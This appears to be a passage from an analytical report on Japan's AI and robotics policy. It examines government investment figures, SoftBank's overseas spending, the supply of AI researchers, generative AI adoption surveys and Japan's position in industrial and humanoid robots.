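Most of the 370 trillion yen is for things other than AI, as the breakdown in Japan's Cabinet Office's *戦略17分野の「主要な製品・技術等」における官民投資額* makes clear:

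| Item | Expected investment | By fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors for physical AI systems | 68.0 trillion yen | 2040 |
| Cloud services, data centres and batteries | 32.7 trillion yen | 2035 |
| Video games | 24.5 trillion yen | 2033 |
| Vertical AI | 23.1 trillion yen | 2040 |
| Physical AI, especially robots | 10.5 trillion yen | 2040 |
| Self-driving technology | 8.2 trillion yen | 2040 |

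The government expects more than twice as much investment in video games as in physical AI, and in half the time. Games are a successful Japanese export, so the forecast is defensible, but a headline about "370 trillion yen for AI and other technologies" is misleading.

The plan is also a forecast rather than a budget. Officials asked major companies how much they intended to invest if the government carried out its proposed policies, and added up the answers. Where companies could not say, officials extrapolated from market growth. They used mechanical assumptions for the government's share, which depends on how quickly each technology moves from research to mass production. The table does not separate public from private money.

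Some items also overlap. The amounts for all the products add up to about 420 trillion yen, and the Cabinet Office removed duplicates to reach its total of more than 370 trillion. Physical AI, vertical AI and chips together come to 101.6 trillion yen, or about $630 billion at the mid-2026 rate of roughly 162 yen to the dollar. Even if these three do not overlap, their fifteen-year total is slightly less than the four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

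The government intends to move funding for the fields that matter most for economic security into a separate special account, with money provided over several years. It also intends to issue bridge bonds, which let it borrow now against a named source of later repayment. Multi-year funding would help chipmakers and model developers, which cannot plan a five-year project around a budget that Parliament settles every spring.

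### The smaller programmes

Under its own framework for AI and chips, the economy ministry aims to provide more than 10 trillion yen of public support by 2030 and to bring combined public and private investment to more than 50 trillion yen, according to the Japan Science and Technology Agency's *Two working groups hold inaugural meetings* (2026). When the government announced the framework in November 2024, about 6 trillion yen of the public support was for subsidies and research contracts. The other 4 trillion or more was for financial support such as share purchases and loan guarantees, much of which the state could recover.

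Ten trillion yen is about $62 billion. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in grants for chip factories, although American chipmakers also receive a generous tax credit. China's third national chip fund, from 2024, has 344 billion yuan, or about $48 billion. Japan is therefore mainly short of private investment, since its government is spending on a similar scale to the two leaders' main chip programmes despite having a much smaller economy.

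Rapidus receives a large share of the public money. Digital Today's *Japan to inject about 6 trillion won into Rapidus* puts the company's cumulative state support at 2.35 trillion yen, more than twice what Noetra can receive.

Noetra's trillion yen, of which 387.3 billion is for the first year, comes from FRONTia, a programme that NEDO runs for the economy ministry. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) reports the same money as "$6 billion" for a Japanese AI model, and other reports describe it as "one trillion yen for physical AI". Adding these figures together would count the money two or three times.

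In a video message summarised in GENIAC's *Event Report* (2026), Prime Minister Takaichi described FRONTia as the first step towards 80 trillion yen of investment in physical AI and chips by fiscal 2040. That figure is evidently the 10.5 trillion for physical AI plus the 68 trillion for chips, rounded up.

| Headline figure | Whose money | Period | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 370 trillion yen | Public and private | Fiscal 2026–40 | Contains the 80 trillion |
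| 80 trillion yen | Public and private | To fiscal 2040 | Physical AI and chips only |
| Over 50 trillion yen | Public and private | Ministry's AI and chip framework | Largely the same factories and research as the 80 trillion |
| Over 10 trillion yen | Public | To 2030 | Public part of the 50 trillion |
| 1 trillion yen, or $6 billion | Public | Fiscal 2026–30 | FRONTia, within the larger totals |
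| 1 trillion yen | Private | Target in the first AI Basic Plan | Separate from FRONTia |

The private investment in the last row is separate from FRONTia. It is the roughly 1 trillion yen that the government aimed to attract in its first AI Basic Plan, of December 2025. That is more than five times what Japanese AI companies raised in 2025 by Stanford HAI's measure, although the government may also be counting companies' own capital spending.

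A third figure comes from Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, who said in March 2026 that the government intended to invest more than 1 trillion yen in AI "in the near future", as JST reports. FRONTia probably makes up most of this sum, since NEDO began accepting proposals for the programme in the same month.

#### What taxpayers get

AIST leads the more basic research in the project, while Noetra develops and supplies the models. The trained parameters are to be available within Japan before the project ends, according to NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*. This is a sensible condition for a large grant, because other Japanese companies could keep using the model even if Noetra failed.

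NEDO also hopes to reduce Japan's digital deficit, the difference between what the country pays for foreign digital services and what it earns from its own. The deficit was about 6.7 trillion yen in 2024. A domestic model would help only if companies chose it over an American one. Part of the grant will also go abroad. If Nvidia's Rubin processors cost $50,000 each, the 27,500 for Noetra's planned site would cost nearly $1.4 billion, more than a fifth of the trillion yen.

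### One trillion yen in proportion

Spread evenly over five years, 1 trillion yen is 200 billion yen a year:

200 billion yen ÷ 162 yen per dollar ≈ $1.2 billion

$1.2 billion ÷ $285.9 billion ≈ 0.4 percent

Noetra's average yearly subsidy therefore equals what American AI companies raised from private investors in about a day and a half of 2025. It also slightly exceeds total private investment in Japanese AI companies that year. A single government programme can change Japan's AI industry considerably while hardly narrowing its gap with the United States.

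Noetra's public funding for the first year is 387.3 billion yen ($2.4 billion), which leaves at most 613 billion for the other four years, or about 153 billion a year. Noetra may not spend the whole first instalment at once, but its public funding would still fall by 60 percent after the first year, while the world's AI computing capacity is more than doubling every year. Unless Noetra's shareholders or customers make up the difference, it will probably lose ground to foreign developers even if it meets all its targets. Its four core members each took a stake of more than 10 percent, according to the Jiji Press report *SoftBank, Others Set Up New Firm to Develop High-Performance AI*, and they could afford to invest more.

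Japan's public funding looks much larger when compared with private investment in robotics. Stanford HAI reports that robotics received only $7.8 billion of the world's private AI investment in 2025, while $143.2 billion went to a category that includes infrastructure, general models and research. Noetra's first-year subsidy is nearly a third of the robotics total. It is also four times the $600 million raised in November 2025 by Physical Intelligence, an American start-up building general-purpose models for robots.

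Tesla and Google pay for robotics research out of their own revenue, and Chinese robot makers have state support, so Japan's real share of the world's spending is smaller than this suggests. Still, $2.4 billion is enough to matter in robotics but not in general-purpose models, which is a good financial argument for Japan's emphasis on physical AI. The government hopes to win more than 30 percent of the world market for physical AI by 2040, according to Daiichi Life Research Institute (2026). Its forecast of 10.5 trillion yen works out at $4.3 billion a year of public and private money combined, which may be too little if physical AI becomes as expensive as chatbots.

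### SoftBank's money in America

SoftBank Group, the investment company that Masayoshi Son founded, is Japan's largest AI investor and spends most of its money abroad. It holds the stakes in Arm and OpenAI. It also holds about 40 percent of SoftBank Corp., a separate telecommunications company that owns the Japanese GPU cluster and co-founded Noetra.

SoftBank Group led OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025 and supplied $30 billion of it. In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, which would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion for a stake of about 13 percent. That total is around 10.5 trillion yen, ten times the most that Noetra can receive from the state.

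Stanford HAI's index assigns investment to the country of the company that receives it, so the $30 billion SoftBank invested in 2025 counts as American. That sum was about a tenth of the American total and 27 times all private AI investment in Japan. If the index went by the investor's country instead, Japan would probably have ranked second in the world that year, ahead of China.

That ranking would be a poor measure of what Japan can do with AI. OpenAI's engineers work mostly in San Francisco, its models run mostly in American data centres, and SoftBank, with 13 percent of the shares, cannot tell it what to build. If the United States stopped American companies from serving Japan, Japanese factories would lose the service even though SoftBank still owned its shares. Japan's gain from the investment is a claim on OpenAI's future profits, which belongs to SoftBank's shareholders, many of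 whom are foreign.

Some of the capital is not really Japanese either. SoftBank sold its Nvidia shares for $5.8 billion in October 2025 to help pay for its AI investments, and in March 2026 it arranged a $40 billion bridge loan from American and Japanese banks, largely for OpenAI. This is risky because a sharp fall in OpenAI's value would leave SoftBank with heavy debts and less money for projects in Japan.

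Japan gets some capability from SoftBank's relationship with OpenAI. The two companies have a joint venture that adapts OpenAI's products for Japanese companies, and SoftBank said in 2025 that its group would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's technology. This should give Japanese engineers experience of deploying advanced AI in large organisations. It also makes those organisations more dependent on one American supplier, although the government wants to reduce such dependence.

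SoftBank may learn more from building data centres. It is a founding partner in Stargate, a plan announced in January 2025 with OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years. This is also a planned total, and much of it has to come from lenders and other partners. Oracle alone has contracted to supply Stargate with 4.5 GW of computing capacity from 2027, nearly seven times the combined capacity of Japan's four largest data-centre operators. People who have worked on sites of that size could be very useful at Tomakomai or Sakai, if SoftBank brings them to Japan.

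The Japanese state is also financing American infrastructure. In its 2025 trade agreement with the United States, Japan promised to invest $550 billion there, mostly through loans and guarantees from two public institutions, the Japan Bank for International Cooperation and Nippon Export and Investment Insurance. One of the first projects, announced in February 2026, is a gas power plant in Ohio, costing up to $33 billion, that a SoftBank subsidiary is to run. Japan's lenders should get their money back with interest, unlike with a grant. But the plant's 9.2 GW would supply data centres in Ohio, while SoftBank's site in Hokkaido is starting with 50 MW.

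## People and research

Japan had 6,280 leading AI authors and inventors in 2025, compared with 220,520 in the United States, according to the count Stanford HAI uses. Japan ranked fifteenth of 21 countries, just behind Singapore, which has about a twentieth of Japan's population.

The research firm Zeki compiled these data by looking for visible work such as papers, datasets and new models. It would miss an engineer at Toyota who improves a robot's vision but publishes nothing, and Japanese manufacturers employ many such people. The figure for Japan is therefore probably too low. Even if the true number were three times as high, the United States would still have nearly 12 times as many, or four times as many per head. Zeki does not cover China.

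| Measure | United States | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 220,520 | No figure | 6,280 |
| The same, per 100,000 people | 65 | No figure | 5 |
| New doctorates in all subjects, about 2023 | 58,000 | 87,000 | 16,000 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited in AI, 2024 | 46 | 41 | Not in the ten places listed |
| AI patents granted, 2024 | 15,900 | 98,000 | About 5,300 |
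| The same, per 100,000 people | 4.7 | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| Share of citations to AI patents, 2010–24 | 52% | 30% | 7% |

### Papers and patents

China accounted for 17.8 percent of the world's AI publications in 2024 and the United States for 7.3 percent, but Stanford HAI counted only work in English and could not assign 39 percent of publications to any country. The most cited papers are a better guide to influence. Between 2021 and 2024, the United States' share of the 100 most cited papers fell from 64 to 46, while China's rose from 33 to 41. A paper counts once for every country with an author on it. Japan was not among the ten places listed. India, in last place on the list, had four papers, so Japan presumably had four or fewer.

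Machine learning researchers publish their best work at the NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences. At ICLR 2026, Chinese universities took the top five places, while the United States had a strong share of the papers chosen for talks, according to BestHub's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026*. There seems to be no good national count for Japan. AI World's analysis of the same conference lists Japanese universities among the significant contributors outside the United States and China. But *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) highlights four institutions from outside those two countries at NeurIPS 2025, and none is in Japan. One is in Abu Dhabi, two are in Singapore and one is in South Korea.

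RIKEN's AI centre, AIP, is probably Japan's largest contributor of papers to major AI conferences. RIKEN AIP (2025) reported 46 papers at NeurIPS 2025, or 0.9 percent of the 5,290 accepted, and RIKEN AIP (2026) reported 45 at ICML 2026, or 0.7 percent. The Chinese company Alibaba had 137 at ICLR alone. Many of RIKEN's authors also work at universities, so adding up Japanese institutions' totals would count some papers twice.

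Japan does much better on patents. It received almost as many per head as the United States in 2024, although South Korea was well ahead of both. Stanford HAI seems to sort patents by the office that granted them, because it treats the European Patent Office as a separate place. If so, a patent that Google obtains in Tokyo counts as Japanese.

Japan ranks third, behind the United States and China, in how often later patents cite its AI patents. This is one of the few measures that support the third-place goal as it stands, but it covers fifteen years, so it partly reflects Japan's past strength. Inventors also tend to cite patents from their own country, and researchers dispute how closely citations follow technical importance. About 32 percent of Japanese AI patents had not been cited after ten years, compared with 19 percent of American and 44 percent of Chinese ones.

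### Why Japan has few AI researchers

Japan awards about twice as many doctorates per head as China and three quarters as many as the United States. But roughly two fifths of Japan's doctorates are in medicine and health, and the number of people starting a doctorate there fell from about 18,000 in 2003 to under 15,000 in the early 2020s.

A doctorate has traditionally been a poor investment in Japan. Large companies hire most of their graduates once a year, move them between departments and raise their pay with length of service. Somebody who joins at 28 with a doctorate has missed several years of rises and may spend the next few outside their specialism. *第6章「日本」* (村田, 2026), a summary of a chapter for the Asian Productivity Organization, lists seniority and slow decisions by consensus among Japan's weaknesses in AI, and puts retraining at about an eighth of the American level.

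Some companies have made exceptions for AI specialists. In 2019 NEC began offering new researchers with strong publications more than 10 million yen a year, about $62,000 at the mid-2026 exchange rate. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. This compares beginners with experienced staff, and OpenAI's shares could lose value, but a Japanese firm offering five times as much as NEC would still be far behind. Matching American pay is possible for ten people, but for a laboratory of several hundred it would take a large part of Noetra's yearly subsidy.

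Women make up only 17.5 percent of Japan's AI authors and inventors, the lowest share of the 21 countries. If Japan matched the American share of 28 percent without losing any men, it would gain nearly 900 people, or 14 percent of the current total.

### Who comes and who leaves

Japan's net flow of AI authors and inventors (arrivals minus departures) was zero in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, so the data do not show the brain drain that 村田 counts among the threats to Japanese AI. On the same measure, a twelve-month average, India was at −16.9, Canada at −7.1 and the United States at 26, down from nearly 325 in 2022.

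A balance of zero could mean that ten people left and ten came, or that hardly anyone moved. The balance also counts a new graduate and the head of a large training project equally, and it misses Japanese students who go to California before they have published anything. So Japan may still be losing some of its best people, but it is not gaining many, even now that the United States attracts far fewer than before.

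Visas are probably not the main obstacle to recruiting researchers from abroad. Since 2023 Japan has offered a special status to researchers and engineers who earn at least 20 million yen a year and have either a master's degree or ten years' experience. They can apply for permanent residence after one year. Graduates of leading foreign universities can stay for up to two years while they look for work. The United States allocates many of its skilled-worker visas by lottery and in September 2025 added a $100,000 fee for many new applications.

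Language is harder to change. Japan ranked 96th of 123 countries in the 2025 English index published by EF, a language-school company. The ranking is only a rough guide because it is based on people who choose to take EF's test. Researchers in Japan can write papers in English, but anyone who has to persuade a factory manager to share data will usually need Japanese. Rakuten made English its working language in 2012, but few large Japanese companies have done the same.

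The government has also been inconsistent. In 2025 it announced a package of about 100 billion yen to attract researchers from abroad. The same year, the education ministry decided that from fiscal 2027 its main support programme for doctoral students would pay living costs only to Japanese nationals. About 40 percent of the recipients had been foreign, most of them Chinese. Those students were already in Japan, often spoke some Japanese and would have been among the easiest researchers to keep.

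### Two different shortages

Japan lacks two groups of people that headlines about a shortage of "AI talent" tend to treat as one. The smaller group consists of people who can lead the training of a frontier model. They choose the mixture of data, use small experiments to predict how a large model will behave, and decide what to do when a run on tens of thousands of processors goes wrong after several weeks. Few people can practise this because each attempt is expensive. Perhaps a few hundred people in the world can do this work, nearly all of them at American and Chinese companies.

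Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many experienced language model developers Japan needs, so the one given here is rough. About six Japanese organisations have trained large language models from scratch. If each has ten people who made the main technical decisions, Japan has about sixty, none of whom gained that experience on a frontier model in Japan. DeepSeek credited around 200 people in its report on V3, though many of them had narrower jobs. Japan may therefore be short of only about a hundred people, but it cannot train them through classroom teaching.

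Noetra is probably gathering many of the sixty in one place, since it borrows engineers from other Japanese developers. This forms a team quickly, and the engineers should spread what they learn when they return. But borrowing engineers doesn't increase the national total, and those whose promotion depends on their original employer may go back just as they become most useful.

The second group applies AI in companies, hospitals and government offices. 村田 cites the economy ministry's middle estimate of a shortage of about 124,000 AI workers in 2030. The ministry produced the estimate in 2019 by comparing the likely supply of specialists with the number that a growing AI market would need. The estimate predates ChatGPT by more than three years, so it is a poor basis for policy now.

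A newer and much larger figure comes from 経済産業省's *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026), the economy ministry's employment forecast. It puts demand for people who use AI and robots at 7.82 million in 2040 and supply at 4.43 million:

7.82 million − 4.43 million = 3.39 million

To estimate demand, the ministry modelled the size of each industry in 2040. It then used past trends to divide the workers by region, education and occupation, and allowed for tasks that machines could take over. To estimate supply, it combined population forecasts with employment rates and similar trends.

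The ministry's 3.39 million covers entire occupations, such as mechanical engineers and several kinds of information engineer, not AI specialists in the usual sense. These occupations already had 2.36 million people in 2022. The projection also depends on the optimistic assumptions that domestic investment reaches 200 trillion yen a year and the economy grows by 1.7 percent a year after inflation, compared with 0.1 percent in the ministry's case without active industrial policy. With slower growth, companies would presumably need fewer engineers.

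Part of the shortage comes from how workers are distributed across industries. In the same forecast, manufacturing lacks 1.25 million of these workers, while the information industry has 1.02 million too many. The ministry also expects 4.37 million more office workers than employers need. Moving a software engineer from a Tokyo IT company to a machine-tool maker in Nagano could help as much as training a new one, but under seniority pay that engineer might have to start again near the bottom of the pay scale.

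### Talent programmes and their results

In the Second AI Basic Plan, Japan's Cabinet Office divides AI talent into five profiles: ordinary users, researchers and developers, people who adapt AI to a particular workplace, governance specialists, and innovators who use AI to change the economy or society. The government intends to improve pay and living conditions for top researchers, hold problem-solving contests, support retraining and study which skills employers need. It also wants to recruit more technical staff for its AI Safety Institute, which will have to compete for them with Noetra and other employers.

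The plan sets no numerical targets for any of the five groups and gives no figure for better pay. Officials had already proposed better pay for researchers from Japan and abroad while preparing the first plan, according to Kyodo News' *Japan to promote domestic AI development for national security* (2025). Nine months later, the proposal was about as vague. The government could at least publish each year how many researchers arrived, how many left and how many stayed for three years.

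The Matsuo-Iwasawa Laboratory at the University of Tokyo combines research with very large courses and has produced start-ups such as ELYZA. Its international data-science course, GCI Global, has reached 7,721 people in 33 countries, as 村田 reports. That is a good result for teaching basic skills, although the figure does not measure how many finished the course or now work in Japan. The laboratory also had five papers at ICML 2026, according to the University of Tokyo's *ICML 2026に当研究室の論文5本が採録*.

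Foreign companies also employ AI specialists in Tokyo. OpenAI opened an office there in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025, both mainly to serve customers, while Microsoft opened a research laboratory in 2024. These employers bid up salaries and may take staff from Japanese firms, but they give specialists a reason to stay in Japan.

Sakana AI is the best example of how foreign researchers can help Japan. Two of its three founders, David Ha and Llion Jones, are foreigners who had worked for Google in Tokyo. Jones co-invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. They had already settled in Japan when they left Google, so they could start a company there in 2023. RIKEN AIP has had similar success on a smaller scale. Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan, who trained in Canada and worked in Switzerland before joining, co-wrote one of the 168 papers that ICML chose for talks in 2026.

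Sakana's example has limits. The company's advertisement for its *Software Engineer (Enterprise)* post requires business-level Japanese and interviews in Japanese, since the engineer may work at a client's office. Even a company with foreign founders must therefore hire much of its commercial staff from among Japanese speakers. *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's Homegrown Foundation Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sakana was also only beginning to train its own foundation model in November 2026. It had attracted excellent researchers, but they had not yet gained experience of large training runs there.

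### Could AI make up for the lack of people?

One counterargument is that AI systems will soon do so much of the work that the number of people will hardly matter. Forecasts from 2026 give this some support for the larger group. A forecaster interviewed by リクルート カレッジマネジメント (2026), a magazine for university managers, estimates that AI could take over more than half the working hours of a computer systems analyst but only 6 percent of an IT project manager's. Allowing for AI agents and robots, he now projects that Japan will have too many workers overall in 2040. 星野 (2026), in *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか*, also expects a growing surplus of IT workers if AI spreads widely.

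The economy ministry, however, thinks faster progress could increase demand for people who apply AI. Both views could be right if companies need fewer programmers and more people who understand a production line well enough to tell an AI agent what to do. Japan has many experienced production engineers, so this change would suit it better than competing to hire programmers.

Automation may not help Japan catch up in research, because automated researchers and their experiments need compute, and Japan appears to be further behind the United States in compute than in people. Japan's Sakana AI built a system, the AI Scientist, that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In 2025 one of three papers it wrote passed peer review for a workshop at ICLR, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. The United States has 35 times as many AI authors and inventors as Japan by Zeki's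 count. Five American companies own about 650 times as much compute as Japan's three best-documented machines. Even if Japan has ten times as much compute as those machines, the ratio is 65 to 1.

Replacing people with compute would shift the competition to compute, where Japan is even further behind. Renting American models should make Japanese researchers more productive, but their competitors can rent the same models. American laboratories can also use their newest systems before outsiders can buy access. With little compute, Japan would depend more on the few people who can tell which experiments are worth running.

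## Use of AI, robots and self-driving vehicles

A country can adopt AI widely without training its own models, because its people and companies can use foreign ones. Japan was slow to start using generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. The draft of its first AI Basic Plan cited a survey in which 26.7 percent of people in Japan had ever used generative AI, compared with 68.8 percent in the United States and 81.2 percent in China. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications ran that survey between November 2024 and March 2025, according to the science journalist 小岩井 (2026), so the figures were already getting old when the government cited them.

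### Personal use

The ministry repeated the survey in January and February 2026, and Japan's share had more than doubled to 58.8 percent. These results appear in the ministry's white paper, *令和8年版情報通信白書* (2026). Part of the rise comes from including people aged 15 to 19 for the first time, since 91.7 percent of them had used generative AI. The new survey had equal numbers in each age group, so averaging the groups aged 20 and over gives a fairer comparison with the year before:

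| | Japan | United States | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have used generative AI, aged 20 and over, 2024–25 | 26.7% | 68.8% | 59.2% | 81.2% |
| The same, early 2026 | 52.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% | 93.1% |
| Use it almost every day, aged 15 to 69, early 2026 | 18% | 36% | 34% | 40% |

Japan's gap with the United States in generative AI use shrank from 42 percentage points to 22 in about a year, but Americans were twice as likely as people in Japan to use it almost every day.

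The survey's usage levels are less reliable than its trend. According to the white paper's summary, the ministry surveyed 1,236 online panel members in Japan and 624 in each of the other countries, all under 70. Such panels probably attract people comfortable with new software. In a late 2025 survey by Japan's Children and Families Agency, only 46.2 percent of high school students who used the internet had tried generative AI, according to Jiji Press' *46 Pct of Japanese High School Students Use Generative AI* (2026). That is about half the panel's figure for teenagers.

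China's figure is also lower in official statistics, which counted 602 million generative AI users in December 2025, or 54 percent of the country's internet users, according to TMTPost's *Number of Generative AI Users in China Hits 602 Mln* (2026). A Japanese Cabinet Office survey of February 2026, which 小岩井 describes in a later article, screened 30,001 people and found that 55 percent used generative AI. This survey also used an online sample, so Japan is probably still behind China, but a 40-point gap looks exaggerated.

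The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *AI Pessimism in Japan* suggests that Japanese wariness of AI may stem from a bleak economic outlook, low trust in institutions, and unfamiliarity with the technology. Unfamiliarity probably explains more of the low use than the other two, because use doubled in a year when the economy and public trust can hardly have changed that much. In the 2026 survey, 38.8 percent of Japanese who had not used text generators said they didn't know how, compared with 18.5 percent of Americans.

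### Use at work

Japanese companies also seem to have nearly caught up. In the ministry's company survey, 86.4 percent used generative AI for at least one task, up from 55.2 percent a year earlier. The figure was 90.9 percent in the United States and 98.1 percent in China. However, the ministry surveyed only managers at companies with at least ten employees that had already begun to digitalise, and more than two thirds of the Japanese companies were large.

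A survey of 96,156 Japanese workers in July 2025 gives a much lower estimate. It counted adoption generously, including workplaces that were only testing generative AI or left its use to volunteers. 日本時事新聞 reproduces the results, which the Cabinet Office showed its expert panel in October 2026:

| Industry | Workplaces with generative AI |
|---|---|
| Information and communications | 46.8% |
| Finance | 38.5% |
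| Energy | 32.3% |
| Manufacturing | 30.5% |
| Public administration | 25.6% |
| Education | 20.6% |
| Construction | 17.7% |
| Logistics and transport | 12.4% |
| Health and care | 8.9% |

Some of these figures must have risen since, especially in public administration, where the central government has been giving its staff an AI platform called GENAI. But Japanese companies also use AI less ambitiously than American ones. They most often noticed benefits in taking minutes and drafting emails, and 27 percent had no organised effort to change how they work with AI, compared with 1.4 percent of American companies.

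The expert panel also saw data from February 2026 on the use of Claude. Japanese use was above the world average for computing, mathematical and office jobs, and below it for engineering, transport and food service. This fits the worker survey, but the evidence is limited because Claude is especially popular with programmers and the data exclude use of ChatGPT, Gemini or a hospital's own software. The world average also includes many poorer countries, so a rich country should be above it. The officials noted that the data do not directly measure overall adoption or productivity.

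### The case for physical and vertical AI

The Japanese government most wants to transform the industries where AI use is weakest. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026) justifies the focus on vertical and physical AI by citing Japan's strengths in real-world operations and hardware.

On this reasoning, Japan's shortage of workers should make its employers keener than others to buy AI and robots. If the robot maker from earlier examples sold a hundred machines to warehouses that cannot find staff, the machines would record their surroundings and actions, including every box they dropped. The company would use the recordings to train a better model, sell the improved robot to more warehouses, and collect more recordings from them. Foreign competitors without access to such workplaces would fall behind. A vertical AI system for nurses could improve in the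 same way, using patient records and staff corrections instead of recorded arm movements.

Japan is short of workers. Outside Tokyo, its working-age population has fallen by about 15 million, or a fifth, in thirty years, according to the Cabinet Office's slides *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026). The slides cite an estimate that robots, automated driving and AI could save 17.2 percent of working hours, equivalent to the work of about 12 million people.

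But a staff shortage creates demand for machines only if employers can afford one that does the job. Construction, transport and care are very short of staff and use little AI. Care homes cannot simply charge more to pay for a robot, because the government sets most of their fees. Early savings can also be modest. One of the white paper's model companies, the property and care group Ainico, spent a year on AI projects such as planning routes for the vehicles that collect its clients. It reported saving 2,247 hours a year across ten divisions, a little more than one full-time job.

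In its background slides for a robotics panel, *AIロボティクス戦略検討会議 第１回事務局資料* (2026), the economy ministry says it expects no large domestic demand for multipurpose robots at present, which makes investing in them risky. It also acknowledges that the government's robot strategies of 2015 and 2019 did not create enough demand to keep production lines running.

The argument about data is only partly convincing. Japanese factories have decades of records, but in the white paper's survey only 24.5 percent of Japanese companies had trained generative AI on internal data or built a database for it to search, compared with 57.2 percent in the United States and 73 percent in China. The existing records may not suit robots either. A welding robot that repeats the same joint produces nearly identical recordings, while a general-purpose robot needs examples of many objects, rooms and mistakes. GENIAC, the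 state programme for AI developers, now subsidises robots for collecting new data, which suggests that officials also consider the existing data inadequate.

Japan's potential advantage is therefore access to good workplaces for collecting data, more than a stock of finished data. That access is valuable, but other countries have it too. China plans to focus its AI research on physical applications in its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, and its factories already have about 2 million industrial robots, according to *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's main source of statistics. The IFR also expects labour shortages to drive demand for robots in China, so China shares Japan's incentive to automate.

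### Robot users and robot makers

Japan was the world's second-largest market for industrial robots until the United States overtook it in 2025. The latest figures come from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The 2024 figures come from a Presseportal release for Japan and from The Gilmer Mirror's *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025) for the United States.

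| Industrial robots | China | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed in 2024 | 295,000 | 34,200 | 44,500 |
| Installed in 2025 | 354,000 | Almost 38,500 | 36,219 |
| In use, latest figure | About 2 million | 393,700 | 450,500 |

Japan's yearly robot installations fell 19 percent, dropping the country to third place. South Korea, with well under half of Japan's population, installed 30,000. The IFR expects slight growth in Japan, with no major recovery soon, and growth of 5 to 10 percent a year in China until 2029. China's electronics industry alone installed 96,400 robots in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

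Japan looks stronger relative to the size of its workforce. IFR counts 446 robots per 10,000 factory workers in Japan, compared with 449 in Germany, 1,220 in South Korea and only 166 in China. But IFR's figure for China in 2023 was 470, higher than Japan's, and Chinese factories have added hundreds of thousands of robots since. IFR must have changed its estimate of the number of Chinese factory workers, so this ranking is not very reliable.

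Installations measure who buys robots, and Japan has traditionally been better at selling them. Fanuc and Yaskawa export most of what they make. The economy ministry's slides give shares of world sales in 2022, with drones included among service robots, which work outside manufacturing. The last row combines the two markets in proportion to their size:

| Share of world sales, 2022 | Japan | United States | China | Europe |
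|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots (0.8 trillion yen) | 65.9% | 0.5% | 15.1% | 16.1% |
| Service robots (2.8 trillion yen) | 11.7% | 35.5% | 33.3% | 15.2% |
| Both | 24% | 28% | 29% | 15% |

Japanese companies thus came third in robots overall, not far behind the two leaders. This is probably the best support for the third-place goal in any part of AI, although many of these robots contained little AI.

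The figures are four years old, and the ministry says Japan's industrial share has been falling. Chinese makers have supplied more than half of China's new robots since 2024, although their share slipped from 57 to 55 percent in 2025. Foreign companies still installed about 159,000 robots in China that year, more than four times as many as all suppliers installed in Japan. Japanese robot makers therefore depend heavily on customers in China, which is trying to replace them with Chinese suppliers.

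### From factory arms to general-purpose robots

A conventional industrial robot repeats movements that an engineer has programmed. It is fast and accurate to a fraction of a millimetre, as long as each part arrives in the expected place. If the product changes, the engineer has to reprogram the robot, which can take weeks. This is worthwhile for a car factory that makes the same door 200,000 times, but rarely for a small workshop or a hotel.

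The newer approach uses a vision-language-action model, which receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the cups on the shelf" and calculates the next movements of the joints several times a second. Developers train it on demonstrations, often recorded by people steering robots by remote control, so that it can handle a cup it has not seen before. According to the ministry's slides, some in the industry say this cuts teaching time from weeks to minutes. However, a robot that succeeds 95 times in 100 would still stop a production line several times an hour.

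Japanese experience should help with that last difficulty. Japan's robot makers know how to build joints that survive years of continuous use, stop an arm before it injures somebody, and fit a machine into a customer's process. Japanese suppliers are also strong in precision gears, motors and sensors, which humanoids need in large numbers. These skills will be valuable if general-purpose robots stay expensive and have to be very reliable.

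Japan's advantages in robotics will matter less if robots become cheap electronics that improve through software. Electric vehicles have already pushed down the price of batteries and laser sensors, and China makes more of those vehicles than any other country. The Chinese company Unitree sells its R1 humanoid for $5,900. According to industry estimates, manufacturers shipped roughly 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, most of them Chinese. Many went to laboratories, exhibitions and other buyers who did not need them to work a full shift, so the sales are weak evidence that humanoids are useful. They do give the makers practice in mass production.

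Japan was once ahead in humanoid robots. Honda presented its walking robot ASIMO in 2000 and stopped developing it in 2018 without finding a market for it. The ministry admits that officials did not foresee how fast AI would make multipurpose robots feasible, and that Japan now trails the United States and China in developing them.

The models that control robots are probably Japan's weakest point. The AI Robot Association (AIRoA), whose members include Toyota, Hitachi and Fujitsu, plans to release a test version of an open-source robot model around June 2027. The American companies Physical Intelligence and Nvidia published such models in early 2025. This lag of more than two years is about the same as the estimated lag of Japan's domestic language models. AIRoA can learn from the American models, and Noetra's multimodal model may later give it a better base. But if Japanese robots ran on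 foreign models in the meantime, Japan's role would be to supply good robot hardware.

### Ten million robots by 2040

In May 2026 the government amended its *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), a robotics strategy it had adopted two months earlier. In the amended version, the government aims for around 10 million AI robots in Japan by 2040. The goals in an earlier version did not include such a number. The government also aims to make Japan a "third pole" alongside the United States and China, with more than 30 percent of a world market it expects to reach 60 trillion yen. This aim is more definite than the third-place goal in the security documents because it includes a specific market and share.

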